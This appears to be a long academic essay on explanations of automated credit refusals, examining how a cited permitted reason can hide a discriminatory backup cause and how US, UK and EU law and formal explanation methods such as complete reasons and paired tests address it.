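Proxies make bias harder to notice. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a model that was biased through a protected feature with one that was biased through a proxy. Explanations helped people notice the bias when they showed the protected feature, but not when they showed only the proxy. With both kinds of bias, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. An explanation can thus mention the feature that carries the bias and still leave people unaware of the bias. Under the formula, telling P that the address was in district 7 doesn't count as disclosing an ethnic bias unless P also knows the district's ethnic makeup.

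The FCA's experiment with credit decisions suggested that more detailed explanations aren't always better. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared a complete explanation, which gives all the causes of a decision, with five other styles, most of which give only a minimal set. They used several situations, including a bank's refusal to lend to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who wonders whether her age was the reason. They found that no style was best for everyone. People's preferences depended on the decision, who they were and how much mental effort the explanation took.

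Such ratings can show which explanations people like and find easy to follow, but not whether people form true beliefs. If Jane's age did count against her, she might prefer a short explanation about her credit score because it is clear and fits what she already believes about banks. To find out whether it misled her, researchers would have to ask her whether she thinks her age made a difference, and compare her answer with what the system would have done if she had been younger. Goyal and her co-authors came closer, because they knew how their models were biased and could check whether people noticed. They found that telling people about the bias, and about the proxy's connection with the protected feature, made them better at recognising unfairness that worked through a proxy and made their own decisions fairer.

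## Whether a hidden reason counts in ethics and law

Under Rule B, a short contract is enough for a refusal, so an unbiased lender would also have turned P down. P's lender may therefore argue that its bias did P no harm, and that P can't complain about a letter that left it out. The bank can't argue this under Rule A, because the woman would have got her loan if she had been a man.

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this defence in *Texas v. Lesage* (1999). François Lesage, a white immigrant from Africa, applied for a doctoral programme at a public university that took race into account. More than 200 people applied for about 20 places, and the university said it would have rejected him even if it had ignored race. The Court held that he couldn't get damages if that was true. But it added that people who ask a court to stop a discriminatory practice only have to show that they are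 ready to compete and that the practice keeps them from competing on equal terms. They don't have to show that they would otherwise have succeeded.

### What P lost

P can answer that the lender used a standard it had no right to use. If a judge at a piano competition takes marks off foreign players, a foreign player who would have come last anyway still has a complaint, because the judge treated her worse than the others. The same reasoning applies to the program that adds up points, because it gave P a point for belonging to the ethnic group.

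It fits less well if the program stopped at the contract check, because P's ethnicity then played no part in the decision. But P's application was hopeless before P filled in the form. Someone outside the ethnic group with the same short contract would also be refused, but could get the loan with a longer contract, while P could not. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to talk to and chooses to stay, unaware that the door is locked. Whoever locked the door has wronged him, although the lock isn't why he stays.

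P also lost a chance to contest the rule. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that in most American discrimination cases the complainant must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. Someone who has been given a plausible reason is less likely to look for that evidence. The paper also suggests that society demands an explanation only if the decision affects somebody else, there is some value in knowing about a mistake, and there is reason to suspect one. The lender could argue that P would gain nothing from knowing, since P has no loss to recover. But *Lesage* leaves room for a court order against the practice, which could affect P's next application and other people's.

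The lender's defence also leaves out what happens after the refusal. P may waste a year getting a longer contract. If P had known about the rule, P could have gone to a different lender. Taylor makes a similar point in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* about a health insurer that rejects someone because of a pre-existing condition. The person can't change the condition, but knowing the reason still lets her look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

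The wasted year is the clearest loss, and it doesn't depend on whether the ethnicity check ever ran. But the loss isn't specific to discrimination, since P would have wasted the same year if the lender had kept quiet about a rule on debts. The wasted year gives P a complaint about the letter, but a complaint about the refusal depends on whether the lender judged P by a forbidden standard.

### Motives that would have been enough

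Philosophers have asked a similar question about people's motives. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) starts from the view that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they act for the reasons that make it right. In one of its examples, a politician volunteers at a food bank both to help people in need and to advance her career, and either motive alone would have been enough.

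Fearnley thinks it is too generous to praise the politician just because one of her motives is good. She uses an argument from the philosopher Barbara Herman. Suppose the politician had voted for the welfare cuts that sent people to the food bank, and the press planned to call her a hypocrite for volunteering. Her good motive would then conflict with her concern for her career. If she would stay at home in that case, she does the right thing in the original case only because it happens to suit her career.

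A second motive does not always rule out praise, however. Someone who helps a friend move house because he promised to, and also because he enjoys it, still deserves some credit. Fearnley thinks the politician deserves praise if her concern for people in need would also lead her to volunteer in a range of similar situations, and the wider the range, the more praise she deserves. The situations have to be fairly normal. If Aisha runs a marathon for charity, it doesn't count against her that she would have dropped out with a broken ankle.

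Fearnley writes only about praise, but we can apply her approach to a human loan officer who follows Rule B. He refuses P because of the short contract, which we can assume is a good reason. But he would also refuse an applicant of P's ethnicity who had a permanent contract, and such an applicant would not be unusual. So if he treated P properly, it was by luck, and he deserves no credit.

It doesn't follow that the officer deserves blame for refusing P. On Fearnley's account, what the politician would have done elsewhere can't earn her praise unless she also had the good motive when she volunteered. A matching account of blame would require that prejudice influenced the officer's actual decision. What he would have done to other applicants would then show how strong the prejudice was. If he looked only at the contract, he isn't to blame for the refusal. He is still to blame for keeping such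 a rule and, if he knew a longer contract wouldn't help, for letting P think it would.

Some philosophers object that what people would have done bears on their character and not on the act we are judging. Fearnley replies that her account measures how robust one particular motive is, not how good someone is overall. In her example, Lola donates a £500 bonus to charity without hesitation. Fearnley says we think just as well of the donation even if we suppose that Lola is usually ungenerous.

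The objection is stronger against the officer. His readiness to discriminate is a reason to think badly of him and his rule, but it isn't a reason to think he discriminated when he refused P. Darwiche and Hirth similarly distinguish a biased classifier from a biased decision.

### The same decision anyway

Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish whether a decision-maker took a factor into account from whether changing that factor would have changed the decision. American law has used both questions, and P's case shows why it matters which one a court asks. Most of the leading cases are about jobs, but we can apply their tests to the loan rules.

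In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board gave two reasons for not renewing the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle. He had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and he had made obscene gestures at two pupils. The Constitution protected his call to the radio station, and a lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a substantial part in its decision. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it could leave Doyle better off than if he had never made the call. Under the Court's own test, an employee must first show that protected conduct was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer can then avoid liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without that conduct.

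The bank can't show this under Rule A, because it would have lent to a man on the same income, but the lender can show it under Rule B because of the short contract. The board had at least told Doyle the forbidden reason. If it had mentioned only the gestures, its letter would have been true but misleading, like the one P received.

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court took a similar approach to sex discrimination at work. An accounting firm had put off making Ann Hopkins a partner. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and one advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. Four justices said that sex is a motivating factor if a truthful list of the employer's reasons at the moment of the decision would include it. The employer could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering sex.

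The dissenting justices wanted Hopkins to prove that sex was a but-for cause. The four justices replied with an example of overdetermination. If two forces push an object, and either would have moved it alone, the dissenters' test implies that neither force moved it, which can't be right. The four justices also said that an employer can't defend itself with a legitimate reason that didn't motivate it at the time. So if a program checks ethnicity first, refuses P and never looks at the contract, the lender can't rely on the contract later.

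In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress changed the rule in favour of employees. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can't award damages or order it to hire or reinstate the employee. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its practices and make it pay the employee's legal fees.

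Congress made this change for only some kinds of discrimination. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), Jack Gross, aged 54, claimed that his employer had demoted him because of his age. The Supreme Court held that employees who complain of age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause. The Court also used the but-for test in *Bostock* (2020), a sex discrimination case, although it acknowledged that the 1991 Act gives employees an easier one. The employees didn't need the easier test, because their sex was a but-for cause of their dismissal. Sex is also a but-for cause of the refusal under Rule A.

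The case closest to P's is *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). It concerned an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including loans, regardless of race. A Black-owned media company said that the cable company Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. Comcast cited low demand and limited capacity. A lower court had allowed the claim to go ahead if race played some role, but the Supreme Court held that the media company had to show it would have got the contract if not for race. P couldn't show this under Rule B.

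Justice Ginsburg agreed about the test but objected to the idea that the law covers only the final decision. She pointed out that, on that view, a lender could ask white applicants for one reference letter and Black applicants for five. The Court did not decide whether the law reaches beyond the final decision. The answer would matter to P if the program adds up points, because such a program scores members of the ethnic group worse than others even when it refuses both.

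### Influence without a difference

British courts ask whether a prohibited reason influenced the decision. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), interviewers turned down a man who had previously brought complaints of race discrimination. Lord Nicholls said that the law is broken if racial grounds or an earlier discrimination complaint had a "significant influence" on the outcome, even if the interviewers weren't aware of it. The Court of Appeal later explained that "significant" means more than trivial. In *Chagger v Abbey National* (2009), it held that tribunals setting compensation should consider the chance that the employer would have dismissed the employee even without discrimination.

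Sex clearly has a significant influence under Rule A. If Rule B adds up points, P can say that ethnicity contributed as much as the contract. But British law also requires P to show that the lender treated P less favourably than it would have treated someone of another ethnicity in the same circumstances, and the lender can say that it would have refused anyone with a short contract. P's best answer is that the lender gave P a worse score than it would have given someone of another ethnicity.

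The table treats each test as if it applied to loans and assumes that the court knows exactly how the program works. The last three columns show different ways of programming Rule B.

| Test | Rule A | Sum of points | Contract checked first | Ethnicity checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gross* and *Comcast* | liable | not liable | not liable | not liable |
| *Mt. Healthy* | liable | not liable | not liable | not liable |
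| *Price Waterhouse* | liable | not liable | not liable | liable |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | liable | liable, limited remedies | probably not liable | liable, limited remedies |
| *Nagarajan* | liable | probably liable | probably not liable | probably liable |

All the tests cover joint causes, so the woman wins under each of them if she can find out about the rule. Under the but-for test, the lender escapes liability whenever the contract would have been enough for a refusal, even in the last column, where the program refused P because of ethnicity and never looked at the contract. That is hard to defend, because the lender avoids liability by citing a reason it didn't use.

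### Whether a reason that never acted can motivate

If the program checks the contract first and stops, even the tests based on motive probably don't help P. The 1991 Act applies when a forbidden factor motivated a practice and "other factors also motivated" it, which suggests that both factors must have had some effect. The definition in *Price Waterhouse* supports the same conclusion, because if someone had asked the program for its reasons when it refused P, a truthful answer would have included only the contract.

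P would do better to challenge the rule. The 1991 Act covers any employment "practice", and an employer that screens candidates with Rule B has a practice of rejecting everyone in the ethnic group, whichever check comes first. A court could order it to stop, even if a particular candidate's CV would have failed on other grounds. For loans, the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Giving an applicant a worse score because of her ethnicity looks like such discrimination, even if she would have failed anyway, but this is harder to argue if the ethnicity check never ran.

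This question is more pressing for programs than for people. A loan officer who would have refused P because of ethnicity probably also read P's contract less charitably than someone else's. If so, his prejudice influenced the decision, and a court could infer this from how he treated others. The same may be true of language models, since the sentence about Miguel Garcia's religion apparently changed how much weight the model gave to his debts. But with a simple program, the lender can use the code to prove that the ethnicity check never ran. So the code that reveals the discriminatory rule could also protect the lender from P's claim about the refusal.

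### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

All these tests can be applied only after someone has found the forbidden reason. Whether an applicant finds it depends partly on what the lender has to disclose. In the abstract for *What should we explain with explainable AI?*, a PhilTech Talks event, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh says that consumer credit has one of the best regulated duties to explain of any field. She finds it instructive to examine how those explanations still fall short.

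Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, the Act's detailed rules, requires the statement to give the "principal" reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The notice must also state that the law forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. An applicant who reads this next to a reason such as "length of employment" may well feel reassured that the lender didn't discriminate against her.

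The official commentary on the regulation adds several rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- If one factor leads to automatic denial, the lender must disclose that factor.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
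- More than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

Under Rule A, a notice that mentions only the woman's income would therefore break the notice rules, because her sex was as important as her income and so was a principal reason. The same goes for ethnicity under Rule B if the program adds up points. But if the program stops at the contract check, a notice that mentions only the contract seems to comply. The lender never considered ethnicity in P's case, so by the commentary's standard it wasn't one of the reasons. The commentary is meant to stop lenders from inventing reasons, but it also lets them leave out a backup cause.

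On a longer scorecard, a forbidden factor can decide the outcome without being a principal reason. One method the commentary allows compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of applicants who barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and a woman scores 195. Men get 10 points for their sex and women get none, so she would have passed as a man. If half the applicants who barely passed were men, their average score for sex is 5, and she is 5 points below it. If she is 12, 10, 8 and 7 points below average on four other factors, the lender can list those four and leave out her sex. The lender is breaking the law by using sex at all, but it has followed an approved method for choosing which reasons to give.

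A lender that names a forbidden factor in the letter giving its reasons is admitting to discrimination. Leaving the factor out may violate the duty to give reasons, but it makes the discrimination less likely to be discovered. The duty may therefore do little to make a dishonest lender disclose its bias. It is more useful with honest lenders, who have to find out how their systems work before they can describe the reasons accurately.

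The CFPB used to spell this out for lenders that use AI. According to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), they had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons easily. In a later circular, the agency warned them not to pick the nearest item from a sample form if it didn't reflect the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that it withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, and *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the American consumer advocacy group NCLC, points out that the withdrawal notice doesn't dispute the content of any of them. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, so a lender can't treat the withdrawal as permission to send vaguer letters.

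### Meaningful information in the European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22 (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

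An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the formula that combined them. He also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. With all this, she could have seen whether her sex counted against her.

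The Court of Justice didn't adopt his list. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her give her view and contest the decision. The agency also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK.

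By this standard, a truthful letter that mentions only income shouldn't be enough under Rule A, because it doesn't tell the woman that the bank used her sex. But the bank could rely on the Court's statement that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The bank could truthfully say that an income of €100,000 would have got her the loan. A court would have to decide whether one such change is enough or whether the bank has to cover all the data that mattered. Only the second reading would let her contest the discrimination, so it fits the purpose of the right better.

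P is in a different position. If the program adds up points, the lender used P's ethnicity and has to say so. If the program stops at the contract check, the lender can argue that it didn't "actually apply" the part of the rule about ethnicity. But if the lender chooses to explain the refusal by describing what would have changed the result, it has to mention both ethnicity and the contract. The GDPR also generally forbids companies from basing fully automated decisions on ethnic origin, though it has no matching rule for sex.

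A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its system is a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. That could help P, since a regulator who sees the whole rule will notice the ethnicity check even if it never ran in P's case.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Sargeant writes that it has since moved in the opposite direction from the EU. Data protection law used to be an important backstop for people who wanted to know why an automated system had refused them credit, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its safeguards.

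Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right. They can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

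A letter that mentions only income would probably not satisfy Rule A, since the woman's sex is one of the main elements of the decision. A letter that mentions only the contract would probably not satisfy it either if P's lender adds up points. But if the program checks the contract first, the contract may be the only main element. P would then have to argue that explaining the system's "role" includes describing what else it would have checked.

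Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. That summer, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those duties now apply from December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains them, but it relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so applicants may not be able to use it until then.

### When the permitted reason is a proxy

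A lender can comply with all these duties and still hide the problem by using a proxy. Suppose it refuses everyone in the two districts where the ethnic group lives, and tells an applicant that her address was the reason. It has accurately named the factor it scored and the data it used, and none of the duties clearly requires it to say who lives there.

She may still be able to challenge the rule. If the lender chose the districts to exclude the group, that is intentional discrimination. Otherwise, she would need to rely on disparate impact, an American legal doctrine that covers neutral rules that harm a protected group more than others without a good enough justification. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended this doctrine to apply to credit.

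The CFPB removed that statement in its final rule of April 2026. It argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and does not mention the effects of a lender's practices. It also worries that lenders would otherwise start considering race to avoid being sued. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Many opponents said disparate-impact claims are especially important as lenders use more complex AI.

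*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026, and notes that courts may not agree with the agency's reading. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. An applicant whom the lender refuses because of her district may therefore have a better claim if she applied for a mortgage than if she applied for a car loan.

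## How to find and disclose the missing cause

An applicant can't bring any of these legal claims until someone finds the forbidden factor. The obvious way to look for it is to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex or ethnicity, and see whether the decision changes. The researchers who varied the sentence about Miguel Garcia's religion used a paired test like this. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) describes a rougher version that American courts use. An employee who complains of discrimination has to find a "similarly situated" colleague whom the employer treated better and who closely resembles her except in, for example, race or sex. A federal appeals court acknowledged in 2019 that it was unclear how close the resemblance must be. This difficulty doesn't arise when testing a program, because a tester can copy an application exactly.

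The paired test works for the woman under Rule A. It fails for P under Rule B, because P would still be refused for the short contract. It also fails for the woman under Rule C, because she would still be refused for her low income and high debt. A tester who looked only at the last two cases might conclude that neither system discriminates.

### Removing the permitted cause first

The tester can repair the test by removing any other cause that guarantees the refusal before she changes the protected feature. If she gives P a long contract and then changes P's ethnicity, the refusal becomes an acceptance. Under Rule C, she has to lower the woman's debt but leave her income low. If she raises the income instead, the system accepts both the woman and the man, and the discrimination stays hidden. So she must remove enough causes for the protected feature to matter, but not so many that the applicant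 gets the loan regardless of that feature.

The right combination becomes harder to find as the number of features grows. The last row of the table uses the longer rule from the discussion of Shapley values. That rule refuses a loan if income is low and at least one of four other conditions is true: the applicant has high debt, has a short contract, has recently missed a payment or is a woman.

| Rule | Possible pairs that differ only in the protected feature | Pairs that reveal the discrimination | What both applications in a revealing pair must have |
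|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | low income |
| B | 2 | 1 | long contract |
| C | 4 | 1 | low income, little debt |
| Longer rule | 16 | 1 | low income, little debt, long contract, no missed payment |

A tester who doesn't know the rule can try many different applicants. Suppose only one applicant in 20 has a long contract and the lender uses Rule B. If she picks applicants at random and changes each one's ethnicity, she has a 36% chance of missing the discrimination with 20 pairs and about a 5% chance with 60. It's quicker to start with applicants the system accepted, because they have no other feature that would get them refused. Under Rule B, everyone accepted has a long contract and is outside the ethnic group, so changing any accepted applicant's ethnicity produces a refusal. Under Rule C, she still needs some luck, because only accepted men with low incomes reveal anything.

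As with the company's pay gap, the result also depends on what the tester holds fixed. Under a well-known definition by Kusner and colleagues, discussed in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, a model is counterfactually fair if its predictions stay the same when a protected feature and everything it causally affects change, while everything else stays fixed. If ethnicity affected someone's address, the address has to change too. This test can detect discrimination through a proxy, but the tester needs to know what ethnicity causes, and she can't learn that from the lender's records.

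Nora's case raises the objection that nobody can change only a person's race. The paper replies that the test changes the features that most closely predict race. If the decision stays the same, this is evidence that those features probably didn't play a significant part. That seems a fair answer, but it means the test supports a weaker conclusion.

### Looking for ethnicity in any of the reasons

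For a feature with two values, a paired test shows only whether the feature is in every sufficient reason for the decision, so an auditor should also ask whether it is in any of them. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature necessary if it is in every sufficient reason and relevant if it is in at least one. They analyse how hard it is to check for each property in several families of classifiers, and they provide algorithms for two kinds of classifier that scaled well in their experiments.

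An auditor can show that a protected feature is relevant without listing every sufficient reason:

1. Choose some of the applicant's features, including the protected one.
2. Check that they guarantee the refusal, whatever the applicant's other features are.
3. Take out the protected feature and check that the rest no longer guarantee it.

If the chosen features pass both checks, at least one sufficient reason includes the protected feature, because the other chosen features don't guarantee the decision without it. Under Rule B, the auditor can choose ethnicity alone. It guarantees a refusal, but with no features fixed a refusal isn't guaranteed, since the system accepts some people. Under Rule C, she can choose low income and being a woman. Together they guarantee a refusal, but low income alone doesn't, because a low-income man with little debt gets the loan. To show that a feature is irrelevant,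 she would have to rule out every possible choice of features, which can take far longer.

Darwiche and Hirth give a procedure that finds the complete reason, which covers all the sufficient reasons at once. P's case shows why the procedure needs an extra step. The program that checks the contract first refuses an applicant if "the contract is short, or the contract is long and the applicant is in the ethnic group". If we look for what guaranteed P's refusal by deleting everything that isn't true of P, we lose the backup cause, P's ethnicity. Deleting "the contract is long" also removes the rest of that alternative, so only the short contract remains.

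Darwiche and Hirth prevent this by adding, before they delete anything, the conditions under which both branches at each point in the program lead to the same decision. In P's case, a short contract always leads to a refusal, and a long one does if the applicant is in the ethnic group, so both branches lead to a refusal for anyone in the group. The formula becomes "the contract is short, or the contract is long and the applicant is in the group, or the applicant is in the group". Deleting what isn't true of P now leaves "the contract is short or the applicant is in the group", which is the complete reason and includes ethnicity even though the program never checked P's.

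The lender could tell P that the system would have refused the loan *even if* the contract had been long, *because* P belongs to the ethnic group. Darwiche and Hirth define such statements exactly. To check one, we change the feature after "even if" and compute the complete reason for the new decision. The statement is true if the decision stays the same and the complete reason is what follows "because". With a long contract, only P's ethnicity guarantees the refusal, so the statement is true. It corrects both of P's mistakes by revealing the bias and showing that a longer contract won't help.

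Suppose a regulator required lenders to say, for every reason they cite, what the system would have decided without it. P's lender would have to reveal the ethnicity rule. Under Rule C, a lender that cited high debt would have to add that the system would have refused the woman even if she had little debt, because she has a low income and is a woman. But the lender could instead cite only her income and truthfully say that she would have got the loan with a higher one. The bank using Rule A could do the same. An "even if" statement reveals only a backup for the cause the lender cites, so it doesn't help when removing that cause would be enough to get the loan approved.

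### Questions that the lender must answer

Asher and colleagues require an explanation to include, for every prejudicial factor, a case in which the factor is gone and the applicant gets the loan. This condition applies only to changes within a chosen distance of the real applicant. The revealing changes under Rules B and C alter two entries, so if the limit is one entry, no explanation can satisfy the condition. The bank using Rule A could also meet the condition as stated by describing a man with an income of €100,000, which would hide the fact that changing the applicant's sex alone would have been enough. To prevent this, a regulator would have to insist on the smallest changes.

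They then ask how an applicant could get such an explanation out of a bank that would rather not give it. They model this as a game in which only the bank knows how the system works. The applicant wins when she has found all the counterfactuals that resolve her puzzle and reveal the prejudicial factors. She can always win eventually, but how long it takes depends on what she may ask.

| What the applicant may do | How hard it is to win |
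|---|---|
| Ask for a change that the bank hasn't mentioned yet | exponential in the worst case |
| Also ask about changes to particular features | "PLS-complete" |
| Challenge the bank by claiming that certain features are enough for a loan | time proportional to the number of counterfactuals she needs |

In the version with the fewest options, the bank can offer every irrelevant change first. If there are 20 yes-or-no features and the bank may change up to three at a time, there are 1,350 possible changes to go through, and with 100 features there are 166,750. If she can ask about particular features, she can direct the search, but the problem is still as hard as any in the class of problems where an answer is improved in small steps until no neighbouring answer is better. Nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly.

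A challenge is much more efficient. The woman claims that her salary of €50,000 should be enough. In the game, the bank can't just deny this, because the salary is enough for some people. It has to say what else she would need, which under Rule A is to be a man. Similarly, if P claimed that a permanent contract would be enough, the lender would have to add that P would also need a different ethnicity. P doesn't need to suspect discrimination to make this claim, since anyone would want to know whether a permanent contract is enough before spending a year looking for a permanent job.

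This result is encouraging, but the speed comes from a rule that forces the bank to cooperate, and real banks are under no such rule. The applicant also has to make the right claim. Under Rule C, if the woman claims that a higher income would be enough, the bank can agree. She learns about the discrimination only if she claims that paying off her debt would be enough. Still, a regulator with access to the system could check the bank's answer to a challenge by running one altered application, so a duty to answer would be fairly easy to enforce.

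### The cost of a complete answer

A complete list of sufficient reasons can be very long. If a lender has 20 criteria and refuses anyone who fails at least ten, an applicant who fails all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons for her refusal, one for each way of choosing ten failures. The complete reason is much shorter, namely that she failed at least ten criteria. Darwiche and Ji point out that the complete reason can be compact even when the number of sufficient reasons grows exponentially.

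Checking a single reason can also be hard. An auditor can disprove the claim that certain features guarantee a refusal by finding one accepted applicant who has them, but to prove it she has to cover every possible applicant who has them. If 30 other yes-or-no features can vary, there are more than a billion possible applicants to cover. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) reports that this check is "co-NP-complete" in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every classifier.

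Some classifiers are much easier to check. Darwiche and Hirth's procedure is fast once someone has converted the classifier into a suitable logical circuit, which is possible for some common types, including certain neural networks. Darwiche and Ji derive the complete reason directly from decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions. Their method also handles numbers. If a tree asks only whether income is above €50,000 and above €100,000, every income falls into one of three ranges, and the auditor can ignore differences within a range. A lender that chooses a decision tree over an opaque network therefore makes its decisions easier to audit.

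Another option is to accept reasons that make the decision probable instead of certain. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and Ignatiev, 2022) studies sets of features that raise the probability of a decision above some threshold. These can be shorter than sufficient reasons. Computing them is prohibitively hard in general, so the paper investigates practical methods for widely used classifiers such as decision trees. But a shorter reason can leave out what an auditor is looking for. Under Rule C, the system refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with a low income. If all four kinds are equally common, "low income" passes a threshold of 70% by itself, so the explanation needn't mention debt or sex.

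Proxies pose a different problem, which no amount of computing can solve. Suppose an auditor adds ethnicity to the records of the lender that refuses anyone with a short contract or an address in district 7 or 9. The classifier ignores the new entry, so ethnicity isn't a sufficient reason for any decision. But *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* shows that explanations can change when we include constraints between features. If the auditor adds the constraint that everyone in one ethnic group lives in those districts, belonging to that group becomes a sufficient reason for refusal. The same would be true if the lender avoided the districts because they flood. The constraint shows whom the rule excludes, but to find out why, the auditor needs to know about the landlords, the loan officers or the floods.

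Lenders have their own reasons to keep explanations short. Martens and colleagues point out that telling someone she would have got a loan with an income above $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold, and that with enough explanations an adversary may be able to reconstruct the model. If a credit card company explains that it flagged a payment because it was a round amount, fraudsters will avoid round amounts. Too much detail can also be unhelpful to the applicant. Someone who receives a list of the 100 most important features may not realise that another $200 of income would have been enough.

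These are good reasons for leaving most features out of a letter, but they don't justify leaving out a forbidden one. Mentioning ethnicity takes one line, and a lender has no legitimate interest in keeping its use secret.

### What an applicant can find out alone

An applicant who has only her own refusal letter usually can't discover what it leaves out. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes how Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. The bank wrote that it had based its decision partly on a score from another company, SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer. P could find out more by getting a permanent contract and applying again, because the lender would then need a different reason to refuse. But that would take P a year, which a better explanation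 would have saved.

Applicants can catch false explanations by comparing their letters. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if two decisions have a sufficient reason in common, they must be the same. So if the bank using Rule A claims that a low income guarantees a refusal, the woman can refute this by finding one man who got a loan on €50,000. But true statements about the same system never contradict each other, so thousands of applicants could compare letters from P's lender and find nothing inconsistent. They would have to compare their records and decisions, and even then they would notice the pattern only if some people from the ethnic group had applied with long contracts.

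A complete explanation of one decision may not reveal the bias either. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college favours applicants from rich towns. April isn't from a rich town, but she gets in because she passed the exam, is applying for the first time, and has good grades and work experience, only one of which she needed. Her town isn't part of any sufficient reason for admitting her, even though the college discriminates by town. Similarly, under Rule B, the full explanation for someone outside the ethnic group with a short contract would include only the contract, so it couldn't show that the system is fair.

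Anyone who can submit test applications is in a stronger position than P, because she can invent applicants who haven't yet appeared. If she submits two applications that differ in only one feature and gets different decisions, she has proved that the system treats people differently because of that feature. If every pair she tries gets matching decisions, the feature could still matter for other applicants, unless she has tried every combination. To rule that out, she usually needs the classifier itself in a form that she can analyse.

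### Evidence that the forbidden factor made no difference

Applicants can find out little on their own, so we need to decide what lenders should have to show them. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that people mainly need explanations to judge whether a decision was fair. It proposes that lenders provide two kinds of counterfactual. The first, positive evidence of fairness, identifies a change within the applicant's control that would have led to acceptance. The second, negative evidence, shows that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, would not have led to acceptance.

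The paper bases this on the view that lenders may treat people differently only because of things they could plausibly control. It regards easier changes as better evidence, so "you would have got the loan if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is stronger than "if you had paid off $5,000 and changed careers". This kind of evidence is shorter and easier to understand than a full list of reasons, and it deals directly with the applicant's sex or ethnicity instead of leaving her to draw conclusions from their omission.

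Applying both requirements to the loan rules gives mixed results.

| Rule | Can the lender give positive evidence? | Can the lender give negative evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes, a higher income | no, a man would have got the loan |
| B | no, a longer contract isn't enough | yes, the system would have refused P anyway |
| C | yes, a higher income | yes, the system would also have refused a man |

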